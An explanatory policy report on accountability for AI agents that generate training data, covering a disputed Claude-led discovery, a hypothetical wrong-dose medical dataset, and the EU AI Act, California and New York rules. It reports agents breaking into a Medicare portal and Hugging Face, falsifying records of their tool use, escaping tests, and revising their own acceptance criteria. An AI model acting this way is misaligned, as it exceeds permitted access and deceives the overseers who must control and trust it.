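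Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the same enzymes with colleagues for four years, according to Bot Mutiny. The team had published nothing about them, but it regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. In a New York Times story, republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raised the concern that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

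In October, Mestre told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Mestre has nevertheless stopped using Claude, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026).

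The session transcripts can help with only part of this dispute, because they record what the agents did for 21 hours but not what the model had learned beforehand. To rule out Mestre's concern, an outsider would need the lineage of the training data. To find out who steered the search, they would need every prompt, including those from any earlier attempts, and the name of whoever wrote each one. Anthropic holds these records and the Copenhagen team does not. It is also quite possible that both teams found the repeats independently, since they are in the DNA for anyone to find.

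### What it takes to trace a harm

Someone hurt by a faulty dataset would be in much the same position as the Copenhagen team. Although a habit that a model picked up from thousands of sound items may remain untraceable, a company with good lineage records can often trace a wrong number to its source quickly. *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling it "currently impossible" to tell whether decisions such as refusing a loan reflect a genuine pattern or something that synthetic data introduced.

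*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a middle position. When several agents worked together, investigators may have to accept a reasonable compromise instead of identifying a single culprit, but they can still narrow down where the fault arose if they have detailed records of what each agent had agreed to do. The paper compares this with assigning responsibility within a corporation, which courts have long done.

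### Answering for a choice that someone else made

The argument's most doubtful claim is that people are responsible only for what they chose or demonstrably contributed to. A restaurant owner who lets the cook pick the mushrooms is still responsible for the stew. Similarly, a company that lets an agent choose its sources has itself made a choice, expecting to save money or get better data.

Organisations can also owe compensation when no individual did anything wrong. If every employee followed a sensible procedure and a customer was hurt anyway, there may be nobody to blame, but somebody still has to pay for the customer's treatment, and it should usually be the company rather than the customer.

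The law can deal with missing records by requiring companies to keep them and letting a court draw conclusions against a company that cannot produce them. Poor records then weaken the company's case rather than the victim's.

The objection to strict responsibility is that it may punish people who had no practical control. Suppose a retired pharmacist published a small table of drug facts online years ago, and an agent built a medical dataset on it. Making the pharmacist pay would be unfair and would not make the next dataset safer, because the pharmacist could not reasonably have prevented the harm. It might also discourage others from publishing useful data. The objection is much weaker for a company that sells a finished product, because the company can test the product, decline to sell it, and spread the cost of accidents through prices or insurance.

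### A wrong dose and four companies

Suppose four companies contribute to an app that helps nurses calculate drug doses for children. A developer provides a language model, a data supplier provides tables of drug information, a third company runs an agent that turns such tables into training data, and a medical company trains the model on that data and sells the app.

Suppose a company tells its agent to "make models better at medication questions". The agent finds that models do badly on children's doses and decides to write 40,000 questions about them. For one drug, the supplier's table lists "40 mg/kg". A separate PDF explains that such figures are daily totals and that this drug is given in four doses a day. The agent never opens the PDF and treats the figure as a single dose. A child weighing 15 kilograms should get 150 milligrams four times a day, but the agent's answer is 600 milligrams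 four times a day. The verifier accepts this answer because it checks only the arithmetic, and 40 × 15 is 600. The agent makes the same mistake with other drugs in the table, and one question in 50 ends up with a wrong answer. A medical company trains its app on the dataset and tests it on questions from the same dataset, so the app scores well despite these errors, and a child receives four times the intended dose.

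| Company | What it knew | What it could have checked | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That its model sometimes misreads units, but not that an agent was using it to write doses | How often the model makes such errors in general | Very little, beyond giving a clear warning |
| Data supplier | That the figures were daily totals | Whether the table made sense without the PDF | The misreading, by putting "per day" in the column heading |
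| Company running the agent | That the agent had moved into children's doses, if anyone read the log | A sample of answers against a standard drug guide | The faulty data, by requiring approval for medical subjects or using a better verifier |
| Medical company | That the data was synthetic and that nurses would rely on the app | The dataset and the app, using a pharmacist and independent questions | The injury, by not selling the app until it passed those checks |

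A pharmacist could have read 150 random questions in five hours, at two minutes each, and would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong dose. The agent's choice of subject explains how the error arose, but it does not excuse the two companies, because they could easily have found it.

Contracts between the companies can settle much of this in advance. The medical company could insist on a pharmacist's review, the right to inspect the agent's logs, prompt warning of any fault, and compensation if the data is wrong. The supplier could forbid medical use of its tables or charge more for it. But the child is not a party to any of these contracts, so they cannot take away the child's claim. A promise of compensation is worth nothing if the company that made it is bankrupt. And no contract can make anyone check for a risk that none of the four had thought of.

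### What the revised EU directive changes

The child's strongest claim would be against the medical company. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the app went on sale in November 2026, the old rules apply, and it is less certain that they cover software. A substantially retrained version released after the deadline would probably come under the new rules.

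Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless. The child's parents have to prove that the app was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury. They do not have to show who chose the subject of the data. Once they have presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the parents show that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

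This shifts part of the burden of proof, but the disclosure rule has a weakness. A company only has to disclose the evidence at its disposal, so one that never kept a log has none to hand over. The parents would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. A separate duty to keep records would give them a firmer basis for their claim.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude it. The defence would fail here, because any pharmacist could have found the wrong doses. It might succeed if the app had picked up a harmful trait from data that had passed every known test for harm, and the accountability gap is most real in such cases.

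The other three companies may not be liable under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so was hurt. The preamble to the revised directive also excludes information. A training dataset resembles information, though a lawyer could argue that it is a component of the app, since the directive covers intangible components. The developer's model helped write the data but is not part of the app. If the app ran on that model and the model was defective, the developer could be liable alongside the medical company.

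The directive covers injury, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this limit and contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving clients to bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive also applies only to products on the market, so it offers little help after an incident like the Medicare breach, which happened during internal research.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's proven fault had caused a system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the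 European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act does not entitle an injured child to compensation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents involving agents have intensified the argument over harm done before a system goes on sale.

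### Negligence and agency in common law

For now, a claim against the company that ran the agent would depend on national law. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the parents could sue it for negligence. They would have to show that it owed the child a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury as a result. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that manufacturers owe a duty to consumers when there is no reasonable possibility that anyone will examine the goods before they reach the consumer. The company that ran the agent would argue that the medical company could have examined the dataset. That argument has some force, but a court could well find both companies careless and divide the damages between them.

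In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide how much care is enough. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

$$
B < P \times L
$$

Having a pharmacist spend five hours checking a dataset might cost $400. If one such dataset in 1,000 leads to an injury costing $2 million, the expected loss is $2,000, so the company should have paid for the check. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and nobody has reliable figures for the probability of injury, *P*, when an agent picks a subject its operators never considered. But a company that gives an agent a vague purpose can at least foresee that the agent may stray into dangerous subjects.

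In the law of agency, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them rather than as agents. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

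Treating an agent as an instrument stops a company from blaming it, but it can leave a victim worse off than if a person had done the work. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. If a human annotator had carelessly misread the drug table, the parents could rely on that rule. A program cannot be negligent in law, so they would have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, instructing or checking its agent, and a company with good procedures might owe them nothing.

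Courts or legislators could remove this difference by treating an agent's conduct like an employee's. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold either the AI itself or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable. A judgment against an agent with no money or insurance would not help the child, so pursuing the owner makes more sense for a dataset like this one.

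## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, imposes duties on AI companies before anyone is hurt, whereas liability law mostly matters afterward. The Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU, even one based elsewhere, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

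The Act has two main sets of rules. The first covers high-risk AI systems, meaning finished products for sensitive uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. The second covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots and coding agents.

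A data-generating agent doesn't fit well into either track. The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, not its autonomy, and making training data isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The invoice company's agent would stay off that list even if it chose its own sources and rewrote its own acceptance criterion. The Act can still apply indirectly to the agent's work, through a high-risk product trained on the data or a general-purpose model that the agent runs on or helps to train.

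### High-risk systems and their new deadlines

The app that calculates children's drug doses would probably count as high-risk, because software that guides treatment usually needs an independent check under EU medical device law. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses in Annex III.

Neither product has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The requirements for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the requirements because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe points out that they did not defer the duties for general-purpose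 models.

A product that is on sale before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the dose app first went on sale in July 2028, its maker could keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. The amended text does not specify whether retraining the app on a new batch of agent-made questions counts as changing its design, so a company whose agent supplies new data every week could lose the exemption unintentionally.

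### Article 10 and the quality of the data

Article 10 comes closest to regulating the data an agent generates. A company that trains a high-risk system must properly manage the training, validation and test data, including design choices, the data's origin, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data measures. It must also look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

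These duties apply whether a person or an agent made the data. In the wrong-dose case, the medical company would have had to examine the agent's assumption that the table listed single doses. The company could hardly argue that the error was unavoidable, since a pharmacist could easily have found it.

The 2026 amendments changed little in Article 10. They moved its permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias into a new Article 4a, and extended it to other AI systems and models. A company may use such data only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not be adequate for detecting bias. This condition makes sense for privacy, but it treats synthetic data as a safeguard and not as a possible source of bias.

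Article 10 requires data to suit the purpose of the finished product. The provider (the company that develops the product and puts it on the market) decides that purpose, but Article 10 does not regulate who chooses what data to generate. If an agent decides on its own to write questions about children's doses, the company has to show that the questions suit its product, but not that anyone approved the subject.

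Article 17 requires a company to have a quality management system with written procedures for every operation performed on data before the product goes on sale. The company must also set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. It could reasonably meet this duty by naming someone to approve changes to an agent's recipe for generating data, though the Act doesn't prescribe that. The Act also scales the duty to the company's size.

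Article 25 also requires a company that supplies tools, services or processes for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access the provider will get. This probably covers a company that runs an agent to make training data, since the Act's preamble lists model training among the things suppliers contribute to. In 2026 the European Union made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The medical company would therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to demand the agent's records.

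### Article 12 and what the logs contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor its operation. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

All these purposes concern the finished system. The dose app's log might show that a nurse entered a weight of 15 kilograms on a certain day and that the app returned 600 milligrams, but not that an agent had ignored a PDF two years earlier. The logs are supposed to make the system's functioning traceable, and a training dataset has no functioning to trace, though someone could argue that a system's lifetime includes its development.

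The provider must describe its data in the technical documentation, which it must complete before the product goes on sale and keep for ten years. The documentation includes datasheets on where the data came from and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. The law requires only a general description of the datasets, so a provider could comply without recording each version of a recipe or each request that an engineer refused.

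### Article 14 and the period of use

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The amendments did not change this wording, and the European Commission's *Article 14* shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The person overseeing the dose app must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its answers, disregard them and stop the app.

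On a literal reading, the Act does not require anyone to oversee the agent that wrote the app's 40,000 training questions, because the app was not yet in use and the agent was not a high-risk system. A broader reading relies on the duty to make the app's limitations understandable. A nurse cannot know that the app is unreliable for certain drugs unless someone first works out what is wrong with the training data. But this argument supports a duty to investigate the data and warn users, not a duty to supervise the agent or be able to stop it. The literal reading is therefore better for data generation, at least until a court decides otherwise.

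Article 14 does apply if a high-risk product continues to generate data and train on it after its sale, because the data is then made while the system is in use. Article 15 also requires the company to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Oddly, a company that generates its data before the sale has more time to review it but no duty under Article 14 to let anyone do so.

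Such a product may change without a new assessment if the company described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This would work for an app that adjusts itself within fixed limits, but would be much harder for a product whose agent revises its own acceptance criterion, because nobody could describe the revisions beforehand.

### What the public learns about training data

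The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must document each model for regulators and for companies that build on it, and have a copyright policy. Under Article 53(1)(d), they must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template for this summary as a "common minimal baseline".

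The template covers all stages of training and divides the data by source, such as public datasets, licensed material, websites, users' data and synthetic data. Suppose the invoice company grows and releases a general-purpose model in the EU, and an agent wrote 20 million of the tasks used in the model's post-training. The company might complete the part on synthetic data as follows, with the template's questions paraphrased.

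| What the provider states | The company's answer | What a reader still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it, or someone acting for it, used AI to create training data | Yes | How much the tasks shaped the model's behaviour |
| The kind of data | Text | That the items are tasks with their own environments and verifiers, and which subjects they cover |
| Any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data | The name of a rented model | What instructions the model received, and how often they changed |
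| Any other models that generated it, including unreleased ones | An internal model, with a short description | Whether the internal model had ever gamed an acceptance criterion |

The summary would not reveal who chose the purpose of the tasks, how many drafts the agent rejected, or whether the agent dropped the rule that every task must have a checked answer, so careful and careless companies could give identical answers in it. Companies need to update the summary only every six months, or sooner if further training materially changes its content, while an agent can change how it generates data several times a day.

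According to the Act's preamble, though, the summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, while also protecting trade secrets. Regulators can ask for much more. In 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models as a voluntary way to comply, and its documentation form covers the models and methods used to generate synthetic data. A regulator who read a completed form could at least ask to see the agent's instructions, but the public could not, nor could a researcher who had found strange behavior in the model.

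Evidence suggests that providers disclose little about their training data. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a study led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the indicators. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The study did not check whether companies used the EU template, and it came out before the Commission could fine anyone, so it describes their practices when enforcement began rather than their compliance since.

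### When a model poses systemic risk

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because these models could cause large-scale harm in the EU, a danger the Act calls systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the Act's preamble, computation used to generate synthetic data counts as part of training, so a data-generating agent's computation can push a model over the threshold.

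Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and writing text takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. An agent running on a model with a trillion parameters wrote a trillion tokens of drafts for it. The total is

$$
\underbrace{6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13}}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{12}}_{\text{writing drafts}} = 1.1 \times 10^{25}
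$$

Training alone accounts for 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The result also depends on whether rejected drafts count. If the agent kept one draft in six and only the kept drafts counted, the total would be about 9.3 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply to the model. The preamble refers to activities intended to improve a model's capabilities, which suggests that rejected drafts count too.

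Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These risks can come from the model's development as well as its sale or use. The Code of Practice adds detail for companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

Before releasing a model, signatories to the Code send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A developer that uses a model to write data for its successor should therefore report that use, but a sentence or two could be enough, and the developer does not have to explain what the agent was allowed to decide. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible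 source of systemic risk.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it, and a death within ten. OpenAI had recorded its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August and contacted the agency 29 days later. If the Code covered the incident, the deadline would have been 17 August, but it is doubtful that the Code covers a breach in Australia. Companies sometimes report incidents they don't have to, and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a possible example.

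These deadlines suit break-ins better than faulty data. If an agent puts a million bad items into a dataset, no reportable incident has happened yet. One may happen later, when someone is hurt, but the reporting period starts only once the company knows that its model was involved.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluation before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Evaluators should receive the information they need, which can include relevant training data. In practice, the developer largely decides what is relevant, so the Code does not guarantee the data inspection that Apollo Research wants.

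### Models that never leave the company

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some of those models make training data. Most of the Act's duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

The preamble complicates this by stating that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for supplying a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the training data for a commercial chatbot could well be essential to that product. The preamble adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, a preamble helps courts interpret a law and cannot override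 its articles, and a developer would argue that making data for an unreleased model is plainly development.

| Use of the model that makes the data | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The company rents a model that is already on the EU market | The model's provider has duties for that model; using it to make data adds few for the customer |
| The company uses its own model internally and releases it later | The duties apply in full on release, and the Code expects some risk assessment during development |
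| The company never releases the model but sells another one trained on its data | Disputed for the internal model; the company must describe the data in the released model's documents |
| The company uses both models only for research | Probably outside the Act, unless the models affect people outside the company |

The third case matters most for data-generating agents. Even if the internal model is exempt, regulators can ask how the data for the released model was produced. They would be asking afterwards, though, and a company without detailed records might have little to give them.

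### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's main powers are to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Stan counted 36 people in the office's evaluation unit, who have to cover every advanced model on the EU market. The 2026 amendments promise the office "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the normal budget process.

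Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler says the AI Office has moved from a very cooperative approach to expecting companies to have their documents ready.

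On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks by their agents (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use.

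*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. None of the reported questions concerned how agents make training data. But the AI Office has begun to follow AI R&D automation (the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces new AI) and discussed it with an advisory forum that month.

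*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

Critics doubt that the AI Office can verify what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. It should be able to check claims about data too, since a company can easily write that its agent's tasks all had checked answers.

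The 2026 amendments help a little by having the AI Office supervise many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can demand explanations, order the company to retain data and documents, and inspect its premises in the EU, but not a laboratory in California. A retention order could stop a company from deleting an agent's rejected drafts during an investigation, but it could not recover records the company never kept.

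### Whether the Act can stretch to these systems

The Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic could decide how far the Act applies to AI development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) sets out both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

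The comparison works fairly well for the break-in at Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU, but much less well for training data. A faulty dataset can stay on the company's servers and reach the public only through a model trained on it. Even on the Commission's reading, the AI Office would have little reason to step in while an agent was generating the data.

Those who think the Act can be interpreted to cover these agents have better arguments in its text. Its definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy and for systems that adapt after deployment. Article 10 applies to data from any source, Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and the Code of Practice addresses models that help to build other models. On this view, regulators can require a company to explain an agent's work whenever that work affects a product, without new legislation.

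The opposing view is that lawmakers wrote the Act for a static product. A company states the product's purpose, prepares its data, has a particular version assessed and then sells it, and people oversee it in use. An agent that keeps changing its objectives and criteria disrupts this sequence from the start. The 2026 amendments did little to update this approach. They list "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in the codes for bodies that inspect high-risk systems, but set no separate requirements for it.

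The second view is more convincing about oversight, because the words "in use" are hard to reconcile with the first. But the first view is more convincing about records, because a company cannot truthfully document how it obtained and selected its data unless it knows what its agent did.

Martino Lena also points out that safety depends on decisions such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The same approach would suit data-generating agents, because their acceptance criteria and stopping rules are decisions of this kind.

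Some of this would not need a new law. The AI Office writes the template for the public summary, so it could add questions about whether an agent chose the subjects of synthetic data, whether it could change its acceptance criterion, and who approved any changes. The Commission can also update the list of documents that providers of general-purpose models must keep. Extending Article 14 to data generation would be harder, because it would take another vote by the European Parliament and the member states, which have only just agreed to give companies more time.

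## What do rules and standards outside the EU require?

A developer that sells nothing in the EU can ignore the AI Act, but it may face rules at home. In the United States, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a description of their training data, and its SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary measures, including a White House accord with six companies and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Singapore has issued voluntary guidance on AI agents, and China regulates public services that generate content. Companies anywhere can also adopt international standards from ISO and IEC.

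| Framework | Must anyone approve the data-generation objective? | Must the company disclose synthetic data? | Must it keep records? | May outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, California | No | Yes, to the public, but not clearly what the data was for | No separate duty | Anyone can read the summary, but not inspect the data |
| SB 53, California | No, unless the company's own safety framework requires it | No | Only full versions of documents it published with redactions, for five years | The company must explain how it uses outside assessors, but need not hire any |
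| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | As in California | No, though the regulator could ask | As in California | As in California |
| White House accord, voluntary | Not among the reported commitments | Not among the reported commitments | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Yes, auditors that the companies hire |
| NIST risk framework, voluntary | No, but it recommends clear responsibilities | No, but it recommends checking how much there is | Recommended | Recommended, with no right of access |
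| Singapore's framework for agents, voluntary | Recommends human approval at important points | No | Recommends logs | No right of access |
| China's rules on generative AI | No, but developers need written labelling rules | Regulators can ask where data came from | Yes, on sources | Yes, regulators |
| ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | No, but the company must assign responsibilities | No | Yes, if the company adopts it | Yes, if the company seeks a certificate |
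| ISO/IEC 5259 series, voluntary | No, but it gives directors guidance on data quality | No | Yes, if the company adopts the part with requirements | Only if the company invites them |

No framework in the table makes a person approve what an agent's data is for. Singapore's comes closest, but nobody has to follow it.

### California's training-data summaries

Momha found few, if any, American laws that discuss synthetic data, but named California's AB 2013 as an exception. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers to post a summary of their training data online before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians. Retraining counts as a substantial update if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has no minimum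 company size, so it covers many developers that are too small to fall under other rules on advanced AI.

*California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, gives the current text. It lists 12 topics, the last being whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Explaining what the synthetic data was for is optional. If the company with the invoice tasks released its model in California, it could apparently cover 20 million agent-written tasks in one short sentence. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists synthetic data as one of several broad sources.

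A stricter reading is possible but less plausible. Another of the 12 topics is how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and it has no exception for synthetic data. The developer must also disclose any cleaning or processing and the reason for it, which might include an agent's filtering of its own drafts. On this reading, the company would have to explain that its tasks teach the model to check whether a newer document replaces an older one. But lawmakers are unlikely to have made the purpose of synthetic data optional under one topic if they thought another topic required it. Neither reading requires the company to reveal who chose the purpose.

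California's law may not survive in its present form. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, argues that the law violates its freedom of speech, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries it requires are factual descriptions of a product and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute argues that such transparency laws help people make informed decisions.

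In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty still applied.

At the hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. A yes-or-no disclosure about synthetic data tells rivals almost nothing. A law that made companies publish their methods for generating it would be much easier to challenge as a taking of trade secrets. Requiring companies to disclose those methods confidentially to a regulator would probably be easier to defend in court.

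### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

California's computing threshold could leave out some models that depend heavily on data-generating agents. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, and its agents use another 2 × 10²⁵ to write the data. The total, 1.15 × 10²⁶, is over the threshold, but the training alone is under it. The EU AI Act's preamble counts computation spent on synthetic data. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement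 learning and other material modifications, but not the generation of data. The developer could therefore argue that SB 53 does not apply. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, and it could propose closing this gap.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that never leave the company. The company's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Using a model to write training data for the next one is an internal use, so a thorough assessment would cover it.

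But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The wrong doses in the children's app would fall far short of this definition, though data that taught a model to hide its goals from its developer might create such a risk.

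Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This is probably the most useful part of the law for governing data-generating agents. If a company promised in its framework that a named manager would approve every change to an agent's acceptance criterion, but let the agent make the changes alone, the state could sue. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to leave that promise out of their frameworks.

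Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but faulty data would rarely qualify. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Medicare breach probably would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer because the agents falsified the record of their tool use, but deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

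*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the American law firm DWT, reports that New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's SB 53. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and duties but gives developers less time to report incidents. They have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

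According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York dropped third-party audits and whistleblower safeguards from the final act during negotiations. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who ran the invoice agent and saw it drop a rule would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

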